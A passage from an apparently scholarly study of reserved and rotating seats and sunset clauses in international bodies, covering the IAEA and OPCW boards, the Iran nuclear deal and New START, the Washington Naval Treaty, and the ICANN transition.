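The original Article 155 would not have helped much here, even without the concessions of 1994. Its amendments would have bound only parties to the convention. The 15-year period before the review conference would not have started, because it required commercial production under a plan approved by the Authority. No company has begun commercial mining, and production under an American permit would not have counted.

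## The nuclear and chemical weapons agencies: seats reserved by technological rank

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) both favour technically advanced states when they fill their boards. A designated seat goes to whichever state meets a criterion, so unlike a permanent seat on the Security Council, it could move as a technology spreads, as could the investors' seats on the seabed Council. At the IAEA, early designated members have mostly kept their seats, and newcomers have usually received extra ones. Other members have kept Russia off the OPCW's council since 2023, although Russia claims to have the largest chemical industry in its region.

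### How the IAEA fills its board

Under Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, the 35-seat Board of Governors has two kinds of member. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 states as the "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". Most of these are among the most advanced in the world, and the rest are the most advanced in whichever of eight geographical areas would otherwise have no designated member. The General Conference, in which every member state sits, elects the other 22 to two-year terms under regional quotas. Elected members cannot be re-elected immediately, but designated members can be designated again every year.

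States argued about this system before the agency existed, as Mayhew (2026) recounts from the agency's archives in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*. Most of the 12 states that negotiated the draft Statute in 1956 agreed that the main contributors of nuclear material and technical help should have guaranteed seats. India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and produce "a colonial situation". Denmark feared that a second reserved category, for producers of nuclear raw materials, would divide nations into unequal groups. Belgium, then a leading producer, replied that there would be no agency without the producers. The final text included both categories, but no member could hold a seat in the second category two years running. An amendment abolished that category in 1973.

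| Year | Board members | Designated as most advanced | Which states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 23 | 10 | United States, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, France, Canada, Brazil, South Africa, India, Australia, Japan |
| 1963 | 25 | 10 | The same, with Argentina in place of Brazil |
| 1973 | 34 | 12 | The ten from 1957, plus West Germany and Italy |
| From 1984 | 35 | 13 | An extra seat for China |
| If the 1999 amendment takes effect | 43 | 18 | To be decided |

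All ten original states were designated members again in 1973. Only Latin America's seat had changed hands, going from Brazil to Argentina and back, and both countries stayed on the Board in those years because whichever one was not designated held an elected seat. Both were still members in 2025–26, according to Energy News Africa's *IAEA Elects New Members To Its Governing Board*. The ban on immediate re-election cannot prevent this kind of exchange if it applies only to elected seats.

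West Germany, Italy and China gained their places because amendments created more designated seats, so none of them had to displace an existing member. In 1969 the United States said that the Board had "11 de facto permanent members".

The Board may still have applied the criterion honestly, since most of the early leaders probably stayed near the top of any reasonable ranking. But this is hard to check, because the Statute does not specify how to measure technological advancement. An expert group that began work in 1995 found a fair amount of support for a list of indicators but could not agree on how to weight them. Designated members also vote on their own successors, so a challenger must win over a Board that includes the states it might displace.

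In 1982 Spain proposed a clearer test, under which designated seats would go to the states with the most nuclear generating capacity, as verified by the agency. This resembled Intelsat's rule of allocating votes by each member's use of the satellites. To avoid taking seats from anyone, Spain would have let the Board grow with the agency's membership. It expected 20 states to qualify for designation in 1983 and 23 by 1987. The United States later objected that a Board of 44 would find it harder to reach consensus and might start to act like a legislature. The Soviet Union saw no sufficient reason for such a radical change.

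### The amendment of 1999

The campaign that led to the 1999 amendment began in 1977, when Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan asked for five more elected seats, mostly for Africa and for the Middle East and South Asia. Africa had 23 percent of the agency's members (25 of 109) but only 15 percent of the Board's seats. Pakistan calculated that states in these two areas waited more than nine years on average between turns on the Board, compared with less than six elsewhere.

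For two decades, the General Conference responded by requesting further consultation. In 1984, during this period, the Board agreed without discussion to recommend the extra designated seat for China, which had just joined. China took the seat that year, although the amendment did not enter into force until 1990. The agency could evidently adapt quickly for a major nuclear power, while states asking for more frequent turns had to keep negotiating.

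In October 1999 the General Conference approved an enlargement from 35 seats to 43, with five more designated seats and three more elected ones. The campaign behind the change had sought fairer rotation, but the new rules would raise the designated share from 37 percent to 42 percent.

The amendment has still not entered into force, for two reasons. The first is that two-thirds of the agency's members must formally accept it. Mayhew reports that 68 had done so by 2025, when 120 were needed. The required number was 96 in 2007 and has risen as new states have joined. Only eight states accepted the amendment between 2017 and 2025, about one a year, which is slower than the requirement has been growing.

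The second obstacle is a list assigning every member state to one of the eight areas. The Board must adopt the list and the General Conference must confirm it, each by 90 percent of those voting. The question of where to place Israel made this simple administrative task very sensitive. In 1998 the Arab states said they could accept any solution that did not place Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before a comprehensive peace. Slovenia then proposed raising the threshold for the General Conference's approval from two-thirds to 90 percent and requiring consensus within any affected area for later changes. These safeguards made agreement possible in 1999, but they also allowed a little over a tenth of the voting members to block the list. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft existed, some told him that even having one would be too sensitive, and others said there were several.

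Without the list in the 1999 amendment, states that no regional group has accepted cannot stand for election. There were 17 such states in 2023 and 12 by September 2026. Kazakhstan had tried to join a group for more than 30 years before it announced in 2025 that it would compete with the Philippines for a Far East seat. After hurried talks at the General Conference, the Far East group admitted it. Most of the states still excluded have not accepted the amendment, although its list would give them a group.

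No designated member can veto the 1999 amendment, and the amendments of 1961 and 1970 both took effect within three years under the same two-thirds rule. Indifference and a regional dispute have therefore been enough to keep the 1999 text out of force. Delay is easy because the old Board continues by default and members have no deadline for deciding.

Support for the 1999 amendment may also be weakening. The United States defends it as the proper way to change the Board, but Iran complains of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" and wants a more fundamental redesign.

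### The OPCW's elected council

The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council supervises the organisation's staff and can act when a state appears to have broken the ban. The Conference of the States Parties, which includes all 193 members, elects the whole Council for two-year terms. OPCW's *Executive Council* says that membership must reflect geography, the importance of chemical industry, and political and security interests, and that every state has the right to serve in rotation. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each region is expected, "as a rule", to give some of its seats to the states with the most significant chemical industries. In Eastern Europe, this applies to one of five seats.

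The regional quotas have not changed since the organisation's founding. The Asia Group (2025) compared them with current membership in a statement asking for more seats:

| Region | Member states | Seats | States per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 52 | 9 | 5.8 |
| Asia | 56 | 9 | 6.2 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 7 | 4.7 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 10 | 2.9 |

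The remaining seat alternates between Asia and Latin America, which slightly improves both figures.

Members can also win re-election immediately, so rotation is looser than for the IAEA's elected seats. Dawn reported that Pakistan won another term for 2022–24. Pakistan was still on the Council in 2024–26 and then won the 2026–28 term, according to AzVision.az's *Pakistan re-elected to OPCW Executive Council for 2026-28 term* (2025). Usman's *The chemical weapons watchdog* lists Nigeria, South Africa, Algeria and Ghana as the African winners for 2026–28, the same four states whose terms were about to end. A regional group can therefore make an elected seat nearly permanent by repeatedly nominating the same state, if the other members do not object.

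### Russia's defeats since 2023

Russia had sat on the Council since the OPCW's founding. In November 2023 it competed with Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania for three Eastern European seats and came last, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023) reports. Russia received 65 votes, one fewer than it needed. Poland received 123, according to the Polish government's *Poland in the OPCW Executive Council* (2023).

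Russia had apparently foreseen that it might lose its seat on the Council. During a dispute in March 2023, it reportedly offered to vote for a Romanian candidate to chair the Council in return for a promise that it could keep its seat. This account comes from an official close to the OPCW, cited in a memo by the American think tank FDD (2024), which favours suspending Russia's privileges at the organisation.

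Russia ran again each year and lost each time. In 2024 the seats went to Czechia and North Macedonia. In 2025 Russia received 51 votes, while Ukraine won a second consecutive term with 99, according to *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (Krychkovska, 2025). On 24 November 2026 Poland received 117 votes, Estonia 111 and Russia 46, according to *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS.

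Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, argued that a state that uses banned chemicals as a weapon cannot oversee the ban, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat*. *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected*, from Lithuania's Foreign Ministry, also cited Russia's military aggression against another member.

Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, appealed to the industrial criterion before the 2026 vote. In TASS's *OPCW struck by political segregation*, he claims that Russia has the region's largest chemical industry and 37 percent of the region's declared facilities subject to inspection. He adds that it destroyed the largest chemical arsenal and is among the ten biggest contributors to the budget. If the figures are right, Russia has a strong claim to the Eastern European seat meant for an industrial leader. But the phrase "as a rule"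 allows exceptions, and the members who elect the Council were free to decide that Russia's conduct mattered more.

Russian diplomats also complain that outsiders now override the regional groups. Azar Dzhioev, Tarabrin's deputy, warned in TASS's *EU, NATO members interfering in OPCW Executive Council elections* that any member could in future demand a vote against a regional candidate it disliked. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the risk exists. Regional agreement on candidates gives small states predictable turns on the Council. A large majority that can punish a violator can also exclude a state that is merely unpopular.

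When Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council, it lost a voice and one of 41 votes, but not a veto. Substantive decisions normally need two-thirds of the Council, or 28 votes, so 14 members can block one. Tarabrin claims in TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* that states with shared military commitments now hold more than a third of the seats. If they voted together, they could block decisions without any state having a special privilege.

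The convention also contains a review clause that the Asia Group wants to use. Once the articles on destroying chemical weapons and their production sites have been fully implemented, the Conference "may" review the Council's composition if a majority of the Council requests it. Sri Lanka was already asking for a review in 2017 (Daily Mirror, 2017). States could dispute whether the condition has been met, since the Council was still considering a report on the destruction of abandoned weapons in March 2026 (OPCW, 2026). Even if it has been met, the Conference would not have to hold a review, and the old quotas would continue without one. In November 2026 Russia said it was ready to discuss more seats for Asia, perhaps partly to win Asian votes.

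### Capable states or equal turns

The practical case for designated seats is that a technical agency needs the states that own the technology, because they supply much of its expertise and material and may ignore decisions they had no part in. India defended this view in 1969, welcoming Italy's argument that the Board had to balance geography with the "direct and continuous" involvement of the most advanced states. India had warned of colonial domination in 1956, but by 1969 it had held South Asia's designated seat for 12 years. Reserving a seat for each region's most advanced state had spread influence beyond the great powers and may also have turned some potential critics into defenders of the system.

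Other states rejected any ranking of members. The Philippines argued in 1988 that an organisation open to every state could not justify unequal membership. Governments also often disagreed about what a ranking should measure, and tended to prefer measures on which they scored well. In 1977 the United States wanted to count technology and financial contributions, while Niger thought it absurd to give the main uranium-producing regions so little say. An IAEA working group tested six ways of distributing seats in 1988, using factors that included population and research capability, and concluded that no single factor was enough.

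An agency can also obtain expertise from advanced states without giving them a vote, by inviting them to advise the board or attend its committees. The IAEA opened two committees to states outside its Board in 1988. Powerful states might not be satisfied with this, though. Some IAEA Board members used the term "second-class membership" for a similar arrangement, under which Ghana and Tunisia joined Board meetings without a vote in 1962 after African candidates had repeatedly lost elections.

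Those early defeats also show the risk of relying on elections alone, since a majority can repeatedly pass over a whole region. Fixed regional quotas solved that problem at the IAEA, but they do not guarantee that every state within a region gets a turn. Equal rotation would also need a limit on consecutive terms and a rule for choosing the next state.

For designated seats to move as technology spreads, the agency would need a published measure of technological rank, someone other than the incumbents to apply it, and a fixed number of seats so that a newcomer could displace an incumbent. The IAEA has done none of this consistently, and its designated group has grown more than it has changed. But a strict technical formula would also protect a leading state that broke the rules. The OPCW's members could remove Russia because its industrial rank did not give it an automatic right to a seat.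 Russia has remained in the organisation and continued to stand for election, so at least in this case, losing a reserved place did not drive a powerful state out.

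## The Iran nuclear deal and New START: limits that ended on a fixed date

When a sunset clause ends a privileged vote, it mainly hurts the state that held the vote. In arms control, sunset clauses usually end limits on weapons or on the material for making them, and people in other countries may depend on those limits for their safety. The main limits in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran would have ended after eight to 25 years, but the deal broke down long before most of those dates. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, and no binding limits have replaced it.

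### The timetable of the Iran deal

The NPT allows Iran nuclear energy but not nuclear weapons, and enriched uranium can be used for either. Centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235 to a few percent for power reactors, and the same machines can raise it to about 90 percent for a bomb. Under the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for relief from nuclear-related sanctions. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

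| Duration | Limit or duty |
|---|---|
| 8 years | Tightest limits on advanced centrifuges; Iran could then start building two advanced models, at first without rotors |
| 10 years | No more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges installed at Natanz, the only site allowed to enrich uranium |
| 15 years | No enrichment above 3.67 percent, no stockpile above 300 kilograms, and no enrichment at Fordow, a second site |
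| 20 years | IAEA surveillance of key centrifuge parts |
| 25 years | IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |
| No end date | Iran's pledge never to seek nuclear weapons |

The limits aimed to lengthen Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb. The goal was at least a year for the first ten years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015). Breakout time depends on the number and quality of the centrifuges, the size of the stockpile and how far Iran has enriched it. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* estimates that 300 kilograms was about a quarter of what Iran would need to enrich further for one weapon. At that rate, the roughly 10,000 kilograms it held before the deal would have been enough for about eight weapons. After ten years Iran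 could have added centrifuges, but the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level would still have slowed it for another five years.

The parties to the Iran deal did not promise to negotiate new limits when the old ones ended. They expected Iran to move gradually to a commercial nuclear programme and then to be treated like any other NPT member without nuclear weapons. Their ministers would meet every two years to review progress, but would decide by consensus, so Iran could refuse to extend a limit.

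Some of the remaining sanctions also had an end date. The European Union would lift its proliferation sanctions after eight years, or once the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use, "whichever is earlier". Iran could therefore get this relief by waiting eight years, even if the IAEA never reached that conclusion. With "whichever is later", Iran would have needed both the eight years and the IAEA's conclusion.

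The UN Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal in *Resolution 2231 (2015)* on 20 July 2015. The deal took effect 90 days later, on 18 October, known as Adoption Day. The resolution would terminate ten years after Adoption Day, on 18 October 2025, unless the old sanctions had returned by then, and the Council would stop considering the Iranian nuclear issue. The Council's special procedure for restoring sanctions would end about five years before the limits on enrichment and the stockpile did.

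### How snapback reversed the veto

New UN sanctions normally require the Council to adopt a resolution, which Russia or China could veto to protect Iran. The negotiators avoided this problem with a snapback, a procedure that restores earlier sanctions unless a decision is taken to stop it:

1. A participant that believed Iran was breaking the deal could complain to a joint commission of all the participants, which had 15 days to resolve the matter.
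2. Foreign ministers could then take another 15 days, and a three-member advisory board could give a non-binding opinion in the same period.
3. The commission had up to five days to consider that opinion.
4. If the complaining state was still dissatisfied and regarded the breach as significant, it could notify the Security Council.
5. The Council would vote on a resolution to continue the lifting of sanctions.
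6. If the Council had not adopted that resolution within 30 days of the notification, the old sanctions would return.

The whole process took at most 65 days unless the participants agreed to extend a stage. Russia and China could vote in the fifth step to keep the sanctions lifted, but if the United States, the United Kingdom or France vetoed the resolution, the sanctions would return by default, which favoured the accuser.

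This procedure did not protect Iran in the same way, because although Iran could also complain, notifying the Council would bring back the sanctions against Iran itself. Its practical remedy was to stop complying, and it said in advance that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds for doing so. A state that used the snapback was therefore likely to end what remained of the deal.

### From the American withdrawal to the disputed expiry

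President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He cited the expiring limits as one reason, although IAEA inspectors had found that Iran was complying with them. From 2019 Iran exceeded one limit after another. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions, but most Security Council members said it had lost the right to do so by leaving the deal.

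Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) reports that Iran had by then accumulated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, and that inspectors have been unable to verify the stockpile since.

In August 2025 the United Kingdom, France and Germany triggered the snapback. They had reason not to delay, because the 30-day period had to finish before Resolution 2231 ended on 18 October. The Council did not vote to keep the sanctions lifted, so they returned on 27 September, including asset freezes, a halt to arms deals and penalties for developing ballistic missiles.

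Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions returned. They consider the European step invalid, so in their view Resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October and ended the old sanctions permanently. Tehran Times' *End of the ‘unipolar order’* (2026) quotes China's ambassador, Fu Cong, saying that the Council had also finished considering the Iranian issue. But the resolution could terminate in October only if the earlier sanctions had not already returned, so the dispute depends on whether the snapback was valid. The deal let the complaining state judge whether a breach was significant, which favours the Europeans. It also required that state to describe its good-faith efforts to complete the earlier steps, which left more room for procedural objections.

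The disagreement has stopped most of the Council's own enforcement. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026), members could not agree on a chair for the sanctions committee, so it could not work. China and Russia also rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel's mandate for a year, although 11 of the 15 members supported it. The snapback had prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but the panel's mandate had its own end date, and renewing it required an ordinary vote. Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every member state. France has said it will study how to enforce them, possibly through a monitoring team outside the Council like the one for North Korea.

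In September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). Any new sanctions would be subject to the usual veto. By then, Iran and the United States had been at war since February. A memorandum in June called on Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, and would have waived American sanctions without permanently ending them (WPLG, 2026, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*). But Business Standard's *US-Iran draft proposes uranium transfer, reopening Hormuz within 7 days* describes later efforts to restore a ceasefire after months of fighting and failed diplomacy.

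Negotiators have returned to some of the questions from the 2015 deal. A Pakistani-Qatari proposal reported in November 2026 would again let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67 percent, according to a second-hand account in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026). Weiss also cites a report that in May Trump was willing to accept a 20-year suspension of enrichment instead of a permanent ban.

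### New START and its single extension

New START set the same limits for the United States and Russia, whose arsenals were roughly equal, so neither needed an end date to escape a permanent disadvantage. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the treaty in 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. Each side then had seven years to meet three limits: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

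New START was to last ten years unless the parties replaced it sooner. They could extend it by no more than five years, and neither had a duty to agree. The Biden administration and Russia extended it for the full five years on 3 February 2021, two weeks after Biden took office and two days before it would have expired.

Inspections had already stopped in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that Russia could not admit American inspectors while NATO countries sought its defeat in Ukraine. Russia also stopped the required exchanges of data but promised to respect the numerical limits. New START therefore provided far less reassurance in its last three years than it was designed to provide.

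In September 2025 Russia proposed that it and the United States observe New START's limits for one more year after the treaty expired. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. The parties had already used the only extension the treaty allowed, so making it last longer would have required an amendment ratified by both countries.

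American officials had a serious reason for wanting terms that covered China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that a treaty without China could no longer provide real arms control. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that China's arsenal had grown from 200 warheads to over 600 since 2020. China rejects limits while its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals, and Russia wants any agreement that covers China to include Britain and France. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, saying that an extension "would not have been beneficial" even if it had been legally possible.

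The end date made it easy for the United States to leave a treaty it considered outdated. Leaving earlier would have required three months' notice and a justification on the same grounds as under the NPT. But the parties could have kept their limits while negotiating with China. Keeping them for another year would have given the United States somewhat less flexibility but continued to limit Russia, though Russian compliance would have been hard to verify without inspections.

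No comparable limits have replaced those in New START. Russian and American negotiators agreed in February 2026 that talks should begin soon. Axios reported that they had also discussed observing the old limits informally for at least six months, but the Kremlin's spokesman dismissed an informal extension. The two countries also agreed to restore high-level military contacts.

In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration promising dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the declaration set no timetable and the leaders announced no arms-control talks. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained negotiations, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace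 declaration'*.

### The Washington Naval Treaty: a minimum term and then notice

An earlier arms agreement had a minimum term but no automatic end. The *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), signed on 6 February by five powers including Japan, limited their largest warships. Its replacement schedule would eventually leave the United States and the British Empire with 15 of these ships each and Japan with nine. The treaty entered into force on 17 August 1923.

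Under Article XXIII, the treaty would remain in force until 31 December 1936. If no party gave notice at least two years before that date, it would continue until two years after one did. One party's notice ended the treaty for all five, and they then had to hold a conference within a year. A separate ten-year pause in building most large warships, counted from 12 November 1921, may explain why some accounts give the treaty a shorter term.

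| Agreement | Term | Default outcome at the end of the term |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | At least until 31 December 1936 | Continues until two years after any party gives notice |
| New START | Ten years, with one extension of up to five | Ends |
| Iran deal | 8 to 25 years, depending on the limit | Each limit ends separately |

Japan gave notice in late December 1934, days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. Time reported that "all the world had long expected" the decision. The powers met in London a year later, but Japan left the conference in January 1936, and the treaty expired at the end of that year.

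The clause worked as a safeguard against legal lock-in, because Japan resented its smaller quota and could escape it without the other powers' consent. But the same notice removed the limit on a country that had occupied Manchuria in 1931 and would attack the United States and Britain in 1941. The other powers at least had two years to prepare, whereas New START's limits ended on the day the treaty did.

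Most of the limits on ships in the London Naval Treaty of 1930 expired in 1936, but the treaty's rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships had no time limit.

### Do parties wait for the end date?

Critics of the Iran deal argued that Iran could keep its promises, benefit from trade, and then legally build the programme that the deal had delayed. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that Iran could stockpile advanced centrifuges from the eighth year, giving it a "surge capacity" as soon as the initial limits ended.

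A state can do better by waiting for a limit to expire than by breaking it. Suppose an unrestricted nuclear programme is worth 3 a year to a state, and the sanctions for breaking the limit would cost it 5 a year. Breaking the limit would leave the state 2 a year worse off, so it complies. Once the limit expires, it can have the programme without the sanctions and gain 3 a year. If the limit were permanent, the state would keep complying for as long as the threat of sanctions was credible.

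The state in this example complies until the end date, which may be valuable because fifteen years could bring a new government, better relations or greater security for its neighbours. The argument also assumes that the other parties withhold the sanctions while the state complies. After 2018 Iran faced American sanctions whether it complied or not, so it had much less to lose by breaking the limits.

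Iran's conduct does not test the critics' prediction, because the deal collapsed while most limits had many years left. Japan's 1934 notice of withdrawal is better evidence, because Japan chose nearly the earliest exit the treaty allowed. The United States also let New START lapse rather than accept another year of voluntary limits. In both cases the government had come to see the terms as against its interests, and the end date determined when it could most easily act on that view.

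The main reply is that Iran would not have signed a deal without an end date. The Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action* shows that the 2013 interim agreement already promised a final step "for a period to be agreed upon", so the later talks started from a limited duration. Permanent limits would also have given Iran a lower status than other non-nuclear states in the NPT, which any Iranian government would have struggled to defend at home. If the reports of 2026 are accurate, a permanent ban on enrichment is still hard to obtain, even after a war. But these points don't show that 15 years was the longest limit Iran would have accepted.

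The same reply is weaker for the United States and Russia. In the Cold War they signed at least two arms treaties of unlimited duration: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which the United States left in 2002, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which it left in 2019. Each lasted about 30 years, twice as long as New START. A government that wants to leave such a treaty has to do so openly and defend its decision, whereas a treaty with a fixed end date lapses unless both governments act.

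Drafters who cannot get a permanent limit have better options than a single date on which everything ends. They could let the limit continue until a party gives long notice, as the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty did, or require inspectors to confirm that conditions have improved before it ends. They could also make the means of enforcement last as long as the limit, which the Iran deal did not do. Such terms may be harder to negotiate, because a state that accepts a limit only temporarily will want to know when it ends. The NPT's parties removed their treaty's end date in 1995, but a majority could decide that for everyone, while New START needed both governments to agree.

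## Internet governance: an expiring contract and a renewable mandate

From 1998 the United States government oversaw the internet's central registry of names and numbers through a series of short-term agreements, which it renewed or replaced until it let the last contract lapse on 1 October 2016. The United Nations' Internet Governance Forum also began with a fixed term, which states renewed twice before making the forum permanent in December 2025. Neither arrangement was a treaty, but both had end dates that critics could use to press for change.

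### The registry and the American contract

Computers find each other on the internet by numeric addresses, and the domain name system matches those addresses to names that people can remember. The root zone file, at the top of the system, lists endings such as .com and .fr and the servers that hold their records. If someone deleted a country's ending from the file, websites and email addresses that use it would gradually stop working for most of the world.

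Maintaining this file is one of the "IANA functions", named after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, oversaw this work. Its *IANA Functions Contract* also lists allocating blocks of numeric addresses and tracking the technical codes that let different systems communicate among the functions.

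The internet grew out of a network built by the Department of Defense, so the American government at first funded and ran much of the naming system. In 1998 it handed management of the system to a new non-profit organisation in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*, the government had no statutory authority over the system. It kept its influence through agreements with ICANN.

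| Agreement | Period | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | 1998–2006 | The Joint Project Agreement |
| Joint Project Agreement | 2006–2009 | A voluntary agreement that either side could leave at any time |
| Contract for the IANA functions | 2000–2016 | Expiry, after repeated renewals |

The contract mattered most, because it let NTIA approve or refuse changes to the root zone file. NTIA never refused one, but many internet users still saw its role as a backstop in case ICANN went bankrupt or fell under the control of a single interest. Other governments could only advise ICANN through a committee, on which the United States also sat.

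### Eighteen years of renewals

NTIA maintained in its *Q and A on IANA Stewardship Transition* (2016) that its role had always been meant to be temporary, but the dates in its *DOC/ICANN Agreements* show that the role lasted for years. The government amended the 1998 memorandum seven times by 2006, five of them in September, the last month of the American fiscal year. It awarded the IANA contract to ICANN without competition and, as NTIA's *Domain Names* records, used an option in September 2007 to extend it for a year. The last version, from 2012, ran until 30 September 2015, with two options to extend it by two years each, according to *The NTIA IANA Functions Contract 2000*, a presentation by the NRO, which represents the regional address registries.

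The contract would end unless NTIA renewed it. Unlike Arden in the sensor example, NTIA could renew by exercising an option, and no other government had a say. Critics could use each end date to object, but they had no power over the decision.

### Why the United States let the contract lapse

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to reveal the scale of American internet surveillance. The disclosures made it much harder to present the United States as a neutral steward of the internet. They were not evidence that the government had abused the contract, because the agency did not need the root zone file to intercept messages. That October the technical organisations that coordinate the internet's infrastructure called for faster "globalization" of ICANN and the IANA functions, with all governments participating on an equal footing.

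On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to give up its role. It described this as the final step in a policy dating from 1998. That policy may explain why the government was willing to leave, but not why it decided to do so in 2014, after 16 years of renewals. The disclosures and the approaching end of the contract's first term in 2015 are both plausible reasons for the timing.

NTIA required any plan for transferring the United States' role to have broad support, keep the system secure and the internet open, meet the needs of the registry's users, and strengthen the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments make policy together. It also ruled out any successor led by governments or by an intergovernmental organisation, so governments that wanted to move the registry to a UN body could not do so through this transfer.

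The groups responsible for numeric addresses and technical codes finished their proposals by the January 2015 deadline, but the group for domain names missed it. ICANN performed the domain name function itself, and the group had to decide whether ICANN should also supervise it or answer to a new outside body. In August 2015 NTIA extended the contract for a year. The option to extend avoided the kind of gap that Madison had feared, but it also reduced the deadline's pressure on the negotiators.

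Many members of Congress opposed the transfer because they feared that hostile governments or the UN would gain influence. For fiscal years 2015 and 2016, Congress barred NTIA from spending money to give up its role. The second ban had its own sunset clause, under which it would not apply in fiscal 2017. A House bill would have continued the ban, but it had not become law when the new fiscal year began on 1 October 2016. The contract expired that day, after a federal court in Texas refused to intervene (Strickling (2016), in *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract*).

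Unlike the Intelsat members who had fixed the end of Comsat's contract in advance, ICANN's critics had no guaranteed end date for NTIA's role, which the agency could have kept until at least 2019.

### ICANN's rules after 2016

Under the transition plan, a new affiliate of ICANN runs the IANA functions for domain names, and ICANN supervises it as NTIA once supervised ICANN. A committee of the registry's users monitors the affiliate's performance, and a periodic review can lead to the work being moved elsewhere. ICANN remained subject to California law, so American courts and legislators kept some influence over it.

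The plan also created the "Empowered Community", five groups that represent address registries, country domains such as .fr, generic domains such as .com, individual users, and governments. Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), the community can reject budgets and ordinary changes to the bylaws, and it must approve changes to the most important bylaws. It can also remove a single director, or every director except ICANN's president, and it can enforce its rights in court. Before taking office, each director signs a resignation letter that takes effect if the community votes for removal.

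Governments have a limited role in this system. They are one group among five, and their officials cannot serve as directors. The board can reject even their unanimous advice by a 60 percent vote.

Fifteen of the 16 voting directors serve three-year terms. They can serve up to three terms in a row, or nine years, and the limit allows a return after a break. No region may have more than five of these seats or fewer than one. The committee that nominates eight of the directors has stricter limits. Its voting members serve for two years, must then wait at least two years, and can return only once.

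The larger change in 2016 was the community's power to remove directors for any reason, since the board already had fixed terms, some of them on a cycle that began in 2003. Rotation at ICANN replaces individual directors, but the same groups keep choosing most of them, a limit that the UN Security Council's elected seats do not share. Adding a group to the Empowered Community, or removing one, requires the approval of both the board and the existing community.

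### The reviews ICANN postponed

The 2016 plan added several scheduled reviews to ICANN's bylaws. Every five years, ICANN must start separate reviews of its accountability, its security work, and its directory of domain registrants. The latest accountability review was due to start in 2023, but the board postponed it twice. ICANN's *Standard Bylaws Amendment*, a 2026 consultation page, admits that the organisation is breaking its bylaws.

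ICANN postponed the reviews because they overlapped, overloaded the volunteers who carried them out, and began again before it had time to act on the previous recommendations. In 2025 ALAC, the committee for individual users, asked the Empowered Community to overturn the postponement. This was the first attempt to use the community's powers, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails*. ALAC needed three groups in favour and no more than one against, but no other group supported it.

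In May 2026 the board approved an amendment that suspends the duty to start these reviews for 12 months, or 24 at most. ALAC petitioned again, and its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) warns that if the pause lasts the full 24 months, the next accountability review might not produce recommendations until September 2029, nine years after the last one reported. ALAC also complains that the other groups dismissed its first petition without explanation, but the country-domain group had argued publicly that the whole review cycle needed rethinking.

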